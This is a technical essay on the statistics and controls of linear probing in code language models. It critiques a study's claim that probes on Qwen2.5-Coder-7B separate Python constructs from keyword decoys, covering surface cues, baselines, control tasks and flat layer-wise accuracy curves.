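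The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for accuracy rises slowly with the size of the test set, from 96.4% when a probe classifies 100 out of 100 snippets correctly to 98.8% when it classifies 300 out of 300. Distinguishing a probe with 97% accuracy from one with 99% accuracy on a single concept takes hundreds of test snippets.

If the published range consists of averages over the 24 concepts, those averages are more precise than the figure for any one concept. With 20 test snippets per concept, each layer would have 480, and an average accuracy of 98% would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The accuracy for `Assert` alone would be as uncertain as before. If the same test snippets are used at all 28 layers, the results are not independent, because a test set that happens to be easy at one layer is likely to be easy at the others.

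All these intervals assume that the snippets are independent, which is doubtful for prompts generated by a script. The checker prompts fall into only five categories, so a test set with ten of them might contain two comments that differ from training comments only in a variable name. The probe would have practically seen those answers in training, and the test would provide less evidence than its size suggests.

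### Unequal classes

The meaning of 97.6% accuracy also depends on how common each label is. A probe trained and tested on all of Wilam's May prompts for an average node type could predict "concept" every time, without using the activation, and be right in 1,484 of 1,533 cases, an accuracy of 96.8%.

The class balance of the July probes is unknown. If the classes were equal in size, a probe that always gave the same answer would score 50%, and the whole published range would be far above that. If the balance were like the one in May, the bottom of the range would be less than one percentage point above such a probe's score.

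The lowest and highest accuracies in the range would then allow very different results on the 49 checker prompts. At 97.6% on 1,533 snippets, the probe makes about 37 errors. If all of them were on checker prompts, it would have labelled only 12 of the 49 correctly. At 99.7% it makes about five errors, so even in the worst case it would have labelled 44 correctly.

Two common measures avoid the problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on concept prompts and its accuracy on checker prompts. A probe that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however imbalanced the data are. In the worst case above, the probe with 97.6% ordinary accuracy would have a balanced accuracy of about 62%, and the one with 99.7% would have about 95%.

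The other measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen concept prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen checker prompt, with ties counting as one half. A probe that gives every snippet the same score has an AUC of 0.5. Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the constant b in the probe's formula. Training on an unbalanced mix tends to push b towards the more common label, so a probe may give every snippet a positive score and still rank all the concept prompts above all the checker prompts. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its AUC would be 1. Reporting both measures helps reveal such cases, where the direction w separates the classes perfectly and only the threshold is wrong.

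Neither measure makes up for a shortage of checker prompts. Holding back a fifth of the May data for one concept gives a test set with almost 300 concept prompts but only about ten checkers. Even if the probe labels all ten correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy on checkers extends down to 69%.

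## Concept or surface cue: what the probe may have learned

Even if Wilam's probes were 98% accurate on many new snippets from balanced classes, they might rely on surface cues, which are features of the text that correlate with the label in these prompts but are not the concept itself.

### Cues in the two sets of prompts

To present a keyword without its concept, a script has to put the word somewhere harmless, and each such place leaves marks in the text. Wilam's five published examples for "break" have these:

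| Category | Example | Cue | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | `msg = "for break results"` | quotation marks | quotation mark |
| Comment | `x = 42  # break` | hash sign | the keyword itself |
| Identifier | `breakdown_count = 5` | keyword inside a longer name | number |
| Dictionary key | `{"break": True}` | braces and quotation marks | closing brace |
| Printed string | `print("break time")` | print call with quoted text | quotation mark and parenthesis |

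Some of these cues are more reliable than others. A `print` call alone doesn't identify a checker, because `print` is also one of the builtins in the concept prompts. A hash sign may identify one every time, because `ast.unparse()` drops comments and the concept prompts contain none unless the script adds them afterwards. Double quotation marks may be almost as reliable, because the published checker examples use them, while `ast.unparse()` normally writes strings in single quotes. A real loop over `['Ann', 'Bob']` would then contain strings but no double quotation marks.

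Length and layout could separate all five categories from the concept prompts. Each published checker example is a single short line. About 60% of the concept prompts place the construct inside a function or a class method, and some add unrelated code, but Wilam describes no such variation for the checkers. `ast.unparse()` also puts the body of a loop, conditional or function on a new line, indented by four spaces. If every checker fits on one line like the examples, a rule based only on line breaks would label every prompt for `For`, `While` and `If` correctly.

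An import fits on one line, so this rule would miss some of the concept prompts for `Import`, but punctuation alone can distinguish most checkers from these prompts. Suppose there are 50 concept prompts and 50 checkers, ten from each category, and no concept prompt contains a hash sign or a double quotation mark. A rule that labels any prompt containing either character a checker gets all 50 concept prompts and 40 of the checkers right, an accuracy of 90%. It fails only on the ten identifiers, where the rest of the name offers a further cue.

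The July probes may have used such cues, but Wilam's paper does not test this. A first test would take minutes, because the text of the May prompts is public and anyone can count the line breaks, hash signs and quotation marks in both sets. The README in piotrwilam's repository lists no prompts from the July experiment, so testing that experiment would require either assuming that Wilam reused the May prompts or generating new ones from his description.

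### How a cue reaches the last token

The probes very probably get one vector per snippet, taken at the last token, and the cue is often at an earlier token. The line `x = 42  # break` ends with the same word as many real `break` statements, so the last position may start from the same embedding. Information about the hash sign has to reach that position through attention. One attention step is enough, and even the first layer's MLP output comes after one, because each layer runs attention before the MLP.

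Suppose a head in the first layer spreads its weight evenly over the T tokens of a snippet. It then adds the following vector to the last position:

M × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

Here e₁ to e_T are the token embeddings and M is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. In an eight-token snippet with one hash sign, an eighth of this average comes from the embedding of the hash sign. The order of the tokens makes no difference. The average depends only on how often each token occurs, which is why people call such a representation a bag of tokens. A linear probe w applied to the average embedding gives

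Σ (n_v / T) × (w·e_v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and n_v is the number of times token v occurs. The probe thus assigns a fixed score to each token in the vocabulary and averages the scores over the snippet. With a strongly negative score for the hash sign, it can recognise the comment checkers without any information about grammar.

Not all of the 28 trained heads in Qwen's first layer spread their weight evenly, and the MLP transforms the result before it reaches the probe. But if the cue shifts many coordinates even slightly, a probe can detect it.

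A study of concepts unrelated to programming shows how much a classifier can achieve with only a bag of tokens. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts. To avoid giveaways, they had a language model write the examples in pairs, one with the concept and one without, both imitating the structure of the same book passage. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something.

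In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's input embedding performed close to chance, as expected from a vector that reflects a single token. A probe on the average of all the input embeddings detected ambition with 87% accuracy before any layer had run. A probe on the last-token vector after the final layer reached 92%. On these short texts, 32 layers of computation added only about five percentage points to what token counts could provide. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns may still leak the label despite the matched structure.

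They also found evidence that the model does more than count words. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences contained the concept, the running average of the embeddings failed to track it, while the probe's output on the last token rose and fell in the right places. This is a good reason to test probes on longer texts, because in a one-line snippet a single hash sign makes up so much of the average that even a crude mixture of the tokens preserves the cue.

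### Where concept and cue come apart

One can tell a cue from a concept with code in which they disagree. Consider a loop inside a triple-quoted string that opened forty lines earlier:

```
template = """
Monthly report
(forty more lines of text)
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

The last two lines are identical to a real loop. If the string closes further down, the syntax tree contains one long string and no `For` node. The experimenter can read the activation at the final `price`, because the causal mask keeps the later closing quotes from affecting it. A probe that depends on nearby tokens will wrongly predict a loop. A probe that treats any quotation mark as a sign that there is no loop will get this example right for the wrong reason. Comparing this file with one in which the string closes just before the loop is more informative, because both contain quotation marks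 and the model has to track whether the string is still open to tell them apart.

Keywords at the start of a line can mislead as well:

```
squares = [
    x * x
    for x in prices
]
```

Here `for` comes first on an indented line, as it does in a nested loop, but it belongs to a list comprehension.

The word `match` is harder still. Python treats it as a keyword only in certain positions, so `match = find(text)` is an ordinary assignment. `match (text)` calls a function named `match`, while `match (text):` followed by indented cases is a match statement. The last two are identical up to the closing parenthesis. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations up to that point are also identical, and no probe can tell the two apart until the colon.

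One objection is that concepts and cues cannot be completely separated, because Python marks its syntax with tokens. Quotation marks, for example, are what make a string a string. Wilam makes a similar point when he describes the identity of non-modular constructs as spread over a keyword, a colon and an indented body. A classifier that detects `for` at the start of a statement, followed by a target, `in`, an iterable and a colon, uses only tokens but comes close to implementing the definition of a for loop.

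The objection is right that no experiment can remove the tokens and keep the syntax. But a probe can depend on tokens in a way that follows the grammar or in a way that merely fits one set of prompts. The rule that a hash sign anywhere means "no loop" fails on any real loop with a comment. The narrower rule that a keyword after a hash sign on the same line has no grammatical role handles commented loops, but it fails on `if mark == "#": break`, where the hash sign is inside a string and the `break` is real. A cue therefore differs from the concept in how well the rule works on code unlike the training prompts, and this can be a matter of degree. The difference is small for simple statements such as `break`, because the concept is little more than an unquoted, uncommented `break` at the start of a statement.

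Failure on hard examples would show a limit of the trained probe, but not necessarily of the model. If the training prompts never included an open triple-quoted string, nothing in the training data would have favored a direction that tracks one. A new probe trained on such strings might find that direction in the same activations.

### Text-only and untrained baselines

The quickest control is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a usable method from research on unsafe prompts. It converts each prompt to word counts, weights rare words more heavily than common ones, and fits a logistic regression using the same training and test splits as the probe. It also tries adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and character count alone. The character sequences performed best and became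 the baseline.

For code, the counts should use the model's own tokens and keep the punctuation, because ordinary word-splitting discards hash signs and quotation marks, the most likely surface cues here. A separate classifier should use length alone, since length could distinguish the classes without any vocabulary.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made this comparison for probes that detect malicious requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5 models. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that uses counts of words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, with most results above 95%. Without the Naive Bayes results, the probes' accuracy might have looked like evidence that the models have an internal notion of harm.

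If a bag-of-tokens classifier also reached 98% on Wilam's prompts, his accuracies would be no evidence that the probes use anything beyond token counts. The probes might still use the concept, even though counting tokens would have been enough. If the classifier reached only 70%, Wilam's interpretation would be more plausible, because token counts alone could not explain the probes' accuracy.

A second baseline is to run the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. Each token in this copy still has its own embedding, and attention still mixes the embeddings at the last position. If a probe does as well on the copy as on the trained model, its accuracy is not evidence that the model learned anything from code.

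*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured probe accuracy on published checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 1B from before and throughout training. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones that differed in a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Averaged over layers, accuracy was 58.6% for the untrained model (step 0) and about 95% from step 4,000 on. Training clearly mattered, but a word-count classifier scored 86% on the same kind of sentences, far above the untrained model.

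These results show that neither baseline can replace the other. The untrained network did poorly on a task in which word counts were very informative, so a low score from an untrained Qwen would not rule out surface cues, since training may have made them easier to extract. An untrained Qwen might also score much higher than 58.6% on Wilam's task, because a few marks, such as the hash sign, recur in many of the checkers.

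### Minimal pairs with identical endings

A more demanding control removes the cues from the data. In a minimal pair, two snippets differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Reblitz-Richardson's word-count result shows the limit of the simplest version. If "betrayed" always appears on one side and "greeted" on the other, the changed word is itself a cue. For code it is better to swap the positions of two words, so that both snippets contain the same ones. The first snippet in this pair contains a break statement:

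```
for price in prices:
    note = " stop"
    break
total = 0
```

```
for price in prices:
    note = " break"
    stop
total = 0
```

The second snippet has no `Break` node. Its third line is a bare reference to the variable `stop`, which the parser accepts even though running the code might cause an error. Both snippets have four lines, the same words and quotation marks, and the same ending.

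The extra space inside the strings is meant to make `break` the same token in both snippets. Tokenisers like Qwen's usually join a word to the space before it, so without the extra space, `break` straight after a quotation mark would be a different token from `break` after indentation. With it, both snippets should have the same token counts, though one ought to check this for every pair. If they do, a bag-of-tokens classifier gives both members of a pair the same score, so its accuracy is 50% whatever its weights are.

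A probe with high accuracy on many such pairs must be using the arrangement of the tokens, which is strong evidence against explanations based on length, layout, final token or punctuation. The probe could still be using either a full grammatical category or a local pattern such as "break right after indentation". Adding triple-quoted strings and varied layouts would help distinguish the two. Both members of a pair should go into the same split, since otherwise one could end up in the training set and the other, a near-copy with the opposite label, in the test set.

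### Testing on an unseen checker category

Researchers could also train a probe on four of the checker categories and test it on the fifth. If the probe relies on quotation marks, it should do badly on held-out comments, because it has learned nothing about hash signs. If it distinguishes a `break` statement from other occurrences of the word, its accuracy should fall much less.

Reblitz-Richardson used this design for a harder set of moral sentences, in which the moral judgement depends on mild words in context. For example, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent or a guilty prisoner. The four types of sentence differed in whether the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles changed the judgement. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth was 84.8% accurate on average, ranging from 80% to 91%. A bag-of-words classifier reached 59.8% under the same conditions.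 The probe was 85.8% accurate on familiar types, so it lost only one percentage point on average when the type was new.

This is much better evidence than a single high accuracy score, because both classifiers were tested on the same change and only one remained accurate. At the start of training, accuracy on the same transfer test was about 55%, so the model learned most of this ability from text.

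Some of Wilam's categories need to be regrouped for this test. Strings, dictionary keys and printed strings all contain quotation marks. If only the strings were left out, the probe could still learn that cue from the other two, so all three should be left out together. Comments and identifiers can each be left out alone. If the checkers in every category are one-liners, a probe that has learned "short means checker" will pass every version of the test, so the concept and checker prompts need similar lengths and layouts before the test is run.

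With about ten checkers per category, the result for any single concept would be very uncertain. Pooling the 24 concepts would give about 240 test checkers per category, enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Accuracy on concept prompts and on checkers should still be reported separately, because a balanced accuracy of 50% could mean either that the probe is guessing randomly or that it labels every new checker as a concept.

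### Shuffled labels

Many papers include a control with random labels, but this control does not expose surface cues. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training examples, trained new probes and scored them on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. They took this as a sign that the real probes depend on a meaningful relation between activations and labels, not a superficial one.

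The shuffling test does not show that the probe learned the concept rather than a surface cue, because shuffling breaks the label's link to the concept and to every surface cue. Suppose a probe recognises checkers by their hash signs. After shuffling, half of the snippets with a hash sign carry the label "concept", so the hash sign predicts nothing and accuracy on new snippets falls to 50%. A probe that used the concept would fall to 50% for the same reason. Abdelwahab and colleagues obtained 87% accuracy from averaged input embeddings, which illustrates the problem, since even a probe limited to token counts would pass the shuffling test.

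Shuffling labels can reveal leakage between training and test data if the experimenter gives each distinct text one random label, keeps that label for all its copies, and then splits the data. If every prompt is different, the probe should score about 50%. If a fifth of the test snippets also occur in the training set, a probe that memorises them gets that fifth right and half of the rest, so its expected accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Abdelwahab and colleagues kept the true labels on the test snippets, so memorising copies with random labels would not help the probe.

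A probe can far outperform a shuffled-label control even when the model has learned only individual examples. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), language models learned which shape goes with which noun. Linear probes identified the right one of ten shapes with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% for shuffled labels. But the models performed at chance on new nouns because they had stored the individual pairings without learning a rule that would extend beyond them.

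### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels become more informative when the same items recur. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from its ability to memorise. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in context. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "walk" got the tag for a preposition, it kept that tag wherever it appeared.

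A probe can only learn this by identifying each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. The random tags of words that appeared in training can carry over to new sentences, which is not possible when every prompt is distinct. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

and prefer probes with a high value. Their results for the first layer of ELMo include:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
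|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the larger nonlinear one can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well. This supports the use of linear probes, though they can also memorise a lot. The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on arbitrary tags is far higher than guessing among 45 tags would give. Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

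Later papers questioned the measure. Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unknown words, which makes the task quite unlike real language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes received vectors from a randomly initialised model. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity, it should have stayed about the same. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and how easily it can extract word identity from the representation, so a low value could be due to either.

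Selectivity also varies with the probe's settings, as the table shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure meant to avoid the need to tune them. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags therefore needs a long description even if its accuracy is high. Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tags as Hewitt and Liang proposed.

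Wilam's task has one label per snippet and no fixed tag for each word, so a control task would need another recurring item, such as the builtins. One could randomly assign "yes" or "no" to `range`, `print`, `len` and the other builtins that appear with `For`, train a probe on some of the variations for each builtin and test it on the rest. If this probe scored 95% and the concept probe scored 98%, the selectivity would be only 3 points, and arbitrary details of the text would be almost as easy to extract from the last token as the concept. Low control accuracy would be harder to interpret. Learning labels for some thirty builtins is more difficult than detecting one hash sign, so a concept probe that relied entirely on punctuation could still have high selectivity.

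## What a flat accuracy curve across layers shows

Wilam's probes distinguish concepts from keywords about equally well at all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One could take this to mean that every layer represents the concepts, or that the first layer does all the computation needed to distinguish them from keywords. To judge either reading, we need to know what makes probe accuracy rise, fall or stay level with depth.

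### Rising curves in image networks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted separate linear classifiers at many depths of several image-recognition networks. Each probe had to predict the same classes as the network itself. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes made fewer errors the deeper they were:

| Place in the network | Numbers the probe receives | Error on validation images |
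|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

Probes on deeper blocks had more input values, which may explain part of the improvement. But the error still falls by 26 percentage points from block 8 to block 13, where the number of input values stays at 1,024.

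The likely reason is that the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier for the 1,000 classes, so training directly rewards the layer before it for making the classes linearly separable. The training loss does not directly reward earlier layers for this. Alain and Bengio regard the separability in earlier layers as a by-product and call its regularity surprising.

A code model also ends in a linear layer, but that layer predicts the next token. Training doesn't directly reward the model for separating real for loops from the word "for" in a comment. So there is no particular reason to expect accuracy on Wilam's task to keep rising up to the last layer, and a flat curve doesn't contradict the results for image networks.

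### Information at one token position

Alain and Bengio started from the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Each layer of an image network computes its output from the layer before, so information about the correct label can't increase with depth. Linear probes still improve with depth because deeper layers put that information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

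In a transformer, the inequality holds for the vectors at all token positions taken together. It fails for a single position. If h_T is the vector at the last position T, then

h_T after layer l+1 = F(h_1, …, h_T after layer l)

so the new vector depends on the old vectors at every position, and attention can bring in information that was previously elsewhere. In `x = 42  # break`, for instance, information about the hash sign reaches the last position only through attention. The snippet as a whole then contains no more information than before, but the last position does.

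In principle, most of this gain can happen in the first layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues found that different prompts already had different last-token vectors after one layer of the models they tested. If the same is true of Qwen, the last-token vector determines the label from the first layer on, and any later change in probe accuracy reflects how easily a linear classifier can extract the label.

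### Why a curve can stay flat near 100%

One explanation for a flat curve is that the label is easy to predict. If a hash sign or a line break identifies most of the checkers, a probe can reach 98% as soon as attention has brought this cue to the last position, and later layers can add at most two percentage points. Unequal class sizes can also flatten the curve. *INSPECT* criticises a probing study by Troshin and Chirkova in which one task was to tell whether a variable had a declaration. A classifier that always predicted yes was right 90% of the time, which left little room for accuracy to differ between layers.

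A curve can also stay flat because the residual stream carries information forward. Suppose a probe's score after layer 3 is +2 for every concept prompt and −2 for every checker, and each of the next 24 layers adds random noise, unrelated to the concept, with a standard deviation of 0.2. By layer 27 the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √24 = 0.98. The same probe would still be right in Φ(2/0.98) = 97.9% of cases, even though no layer after the third had done anything with the concept.

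In an extreme example of unused layers, Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, with a connection that bypassed the first half. Training succeeded, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. A transformer also has a bypass of this kind around every block.

Finally, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a flat curve can hide large changes in how well the classes are separated. In the earlier model of two normally distributed classes, accuracy was Φ(Δ/2), where Δ is the separation between the classes in standard deviations. A separation of 5.5 gives 99.7%, and doubling it to 11 adds only another 0.3 percentage points. Even at lower accuracies, large changes can be hard to see. When accuracy rises from 97.6% to 99.7%, the error rate falls by a factor of eight, from 2.4% to 0.3%, and the separation grows by about 40%, but the curve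 would still look level on a scale from 0 to 100%.

### MLP outputs instead of the stream

Wilam's probes very probably received MLP outputs, which contain only what each block adds, so the residual stream's retention of earlier information can't directly explain the curve. If a block's output didn't differ between loops and comments, a probe on that output would perform at chance. High accuracy at all 28 layers therefore means that every block's output differs between concept prompts and checkers.

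This is a stronger finding than a flat curve on the stream, but it doesn't show that every block processes the concept. Each block computes its output from a stream that already contains the difference, so the output will usually differ too unless the weights cancel it. For example, a unit in the middle of the block might output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z averages 1.0 on concept prompts and 0.8 on checkers, the unit passes on a difference of 0.2, multiplied by its output weights. Qwen uses a smoother function, but the same principle applies. A block has 18,944 such units, and a probe can add up many small differences. The 28 accuracies may therefore all reflect one early difference, so they shouldn't count as 28 independent pieces of evidence.

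Even layers with random weights can preserve differences between inputs. In a small digit-recognition network that Alain and Bengio hadn't yet trained, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, reports a result closer to a flat curve. They kept the trained word embeddings of the language model ELMo, randomized all the weights above them, and ran probes for seven linguistic tasks. On every task, the accuracies at the two random layers differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. For parts of speech, both were 95.7%.

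ELMo is a recurrent network, not a transformer, so the result may not carry over to Qwen. Still, it shows that accuracy can be high and flat across untrained layers.

Another check is to compare one concept's probe directions at different layers. All MLP blocks write to the same 3,584 coordinates of the residual stream, so the directions are comparable. If the `For` directions at layers 5 and 20 were nearly parallel, the two blocks would be writing the distinction in much the same form. Wilam compares the directions of different concepts at the same layer, but his released probe weights would allow this comparison too. Low similarity would be harder to interpret, because probes fitted to few snippets have noisy directions.

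### The layers with the most concept-specific neurons

Wilam's study also measures the concept fraction, which does change with depth. This is the share of a concept's active neurons (those above the 0.5 threshold) that are not also active on the checkers.

In Qwen, this fraction peaks at about layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In DeepSeek-Coder, it peaks at layers 6–7 for both languages, roughly one-fifth of the way through. Wilam describes the gap between the models as 12–13 layers in both languages, but his Rust peaks are only 10 or 11 layers apart. He concludes that where a construct is processed depends on the model, not the programming language.

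Most of the fractions are small. For Python in Qwen, the mean is 0.314 for the six modular concepts, such as `Import` and `Break`, but only 0.090 for the other 18 node types and 0.024 for the builtins.

A peaked concept fraction and a flat probe curve can both be correct, because the fraction counts neurons that cross a fixed threshold and the probe uses differences of any size. Consider a hypothetical neuron with these average values:

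| Layer | On checkers | On concept prompts | Above 0.5 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | neither |
| 19 | 0.45 | 0.55 | concept prompts only |
| 26 | 1.45 | 1.55 | both |

The difference is 0.1 at every layer. If the values stay equally close to these averages at each layer, a probe can use the neuron equally well at all three. But the neuron counts as concept-only at layer 19 alone.

The example also suggests a problem with the peaks. Wilam applies the same threshold at every layer of both models, although the typical size of activations may differ. He reports that nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers passes the threshold for the modular concepts, which he calls saturation. In DeepSeek, almost no neurons pass for these concepts until layers 10–12. DeepSeek's peak at layers 6–7 is therefore where very few neurons pass, at least for these six concepts, so gaining or losing one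 or two can change the fraction considerably. Part of the gap between the models could come from the size of their activations rather than from where they process code. Dividing each layer's values by their typical size before applying the threshold would test this.

Wilam has some further evidence that Qwen's late layers are special. For all 276 pairs of the 24 concepts, he measured how much their concept-only sets overlap and how closely their probe directions align at each layer. The correlation between the two measures was strongest at layer 20 (r = 0.645), and the ablations he counts as clear successes had their largest effects at layers 18–21. The correlation is not fully independent evidence, because the overlap between nearly empty sets carries little information, so the correlation is likely to be weaker at layers with few concept-only neurons.

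### Layer profiles in other code models

Even within one model, whether a curve is flat can depend on the label the probe predicts. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) probed three code models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on accepted solutions to programming-contest problems in 11 languages. They averaged the hidden vectors over all tokens of each solution.

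A probe that identified the programming language scored close to the maximum at almost every layer of all three models. Another probe used the same averaged vectors to predict tags that describe the content of the problem. In Qwen and CodeLlama, its score peaked at 50–60% of the model's depth (roughly layers 14–17 in Qwen) and then gradually declined. In StarEncoder, a much smaller model, the curve was flatter and peaked later.

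Diera and colleagues think the language curve shows that surface identity is available throughout the network, and they consider the curve of little use for choosing a layer to study. Wilam's curve looks much more like this one than like the curve for problem tags. A few characteristic tokens are usually enough to tell Python from Rust, and the same may be true of his concept prompts and checkers. The comparison is limited because an average over all positions includes every token of the program, while Wilam's probes could use only what reached the last position.

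Older studies of code models mostly used tasks that left more room for differences in accuracy. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) had probes choose among 20 node types, and no linear probe exceeded 92.55%. For INSPECT, they drew balanced datasets from a collection of eight million Java methods, so that a probe couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. INSPECT also summarises a study by Hernández López and colleagues, who tried to recover entire syntax trees from activations and found them encoded more strongly in the middle layers. A probe can get part of a tree right, so its score can improve gradually, but a yes-or-no label for a single construct allows no partial credit.

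Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, studied data types, such as integer or list of strings, which source code need not state at all. They generated 90,000 programs in each of three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without. Each program has a gap where a function name belongs:

```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1
def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)
n = 512
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_a` accepts an integer, so it must be the function that is called. At the gap, linear probes on the residual stream predicted three things: the function, the type of its argument, and the type of its result. The control probes, trained on random labels, stayed near chance, so selectivity here is roughly accuracy minus chance. For Python without annotations, the best layers gave these values:

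| Label | Highest possible | SantaCoder (24 layers) | CodeLlama (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the argument | 87.5 | 85 (layer 11) | 84 (layer 16) |
| Type of the result | 87.5 | 40 (layer 12) | 44 (layer 18) |
| Which function | 50 | 4 (layer 12) | 12 (layer 13) |

An argument's type is often visible in a single value such as 512, and the probes came close to the maximum score on it. Finding the result's type also requires working out which function fits and what it returns, and the probes did far worse on that. For these two type labels, selectivity peaked at layers 11–16 in SantaCoder and 14–18 in CodeLlama, around the middle of each model or a little later.

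Gorgone and Carcassi then gave variables and functions misleading names, for example by putting "int" in the name of a string variable. On Python without annotations, selectivity for the argument's type fell from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama. On Java and annotated Python, selectivity had stayed fairly level through the late layers when the names were neutral. With misleading names, it dropped in those layers in both models, a difference between layers that was not visible on the ordinary test data.

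Testing Wilam's probes at every layer on keywords inside long triple-quoted strings, for example, might likewise produce a curve with a clear peak instead of a flat one.

### Measures that still vary near the ceiling

Instead of making the data harder, one can replace accuracy with Voita and Titov's description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. One way to calculate it, the online code, works as follows:

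1. Divide the examples into blocks, starting with a very small one.
2. Send the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the labels are sent, and add up the bits.

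If t₁ is the size of the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over all the examples after the first block.

Suppose there are 100 balanced prompts for one concept, and the blocks end after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100 prompts. Encoding the first ten labels takes 10 bits. At one layer, the probe gives every later label a probability of 0.95, so the other 90 labels take 6.7 bits, for a total of 16.7. At another layer, the probability is 0.6 in the second block, 0.75 in the third, 0.9 in the fourth and 0.95 in the last, for a total of 33.2 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second layer takes about twice as many bits because its probe needed more examples to reach 0.95.

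Voita and Titov used this measure for part-of-speech tags in ELMo and for Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a fixed random tag. Their probes had two hidden layers and were not linear. Layer 0 is the word embedding, and code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Code length, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
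| 0 | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy on the real tags, but the code length is 20% greater for layer 2. The accuracy ranking of these layers also changed with the random seed. Layer 1 was ahead with one seed, 97.48% to 97.31%, and layer 2 was ahead with another, 97.48% to 97.38%. The code length ranking stayed the same. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code length shows that the random tags are much harder to learn.

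The online code would also test the probe on new snippets from Wilam's data, because after the first block, the probe encodes each block's labels before training on them. But a short code would not rule out surface cues, since a cue such as a hash sign is easy to learn from a few examples and would make the code very short.

Reblitz-Richardson proposes another measure, fragility, which tests how much noise a trained probe can withstand. After training a probe on ordinary activations, he adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate of the test activations. He repeats this with standard deviations σ of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and in some experiments also 30 and 100. The smallest σ at which accuracy drops below 60% is the layer's critical noise, and a high value means the probe is robust.

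For a linear probe, critical noise depends on how far the activations are from the boundary. Suppose every test activation is on the correct side of the boundary at the same distance m. Noise moves each activation towards or away from the boundary by an amount with standard deviation σ, so accuracy is Φ(m/σ). Accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 4m. Two layers can therefore both have 100% accuracy on clean activations while one has ten times the critical noise of the other, because its activations are ten times as far from the boundary.

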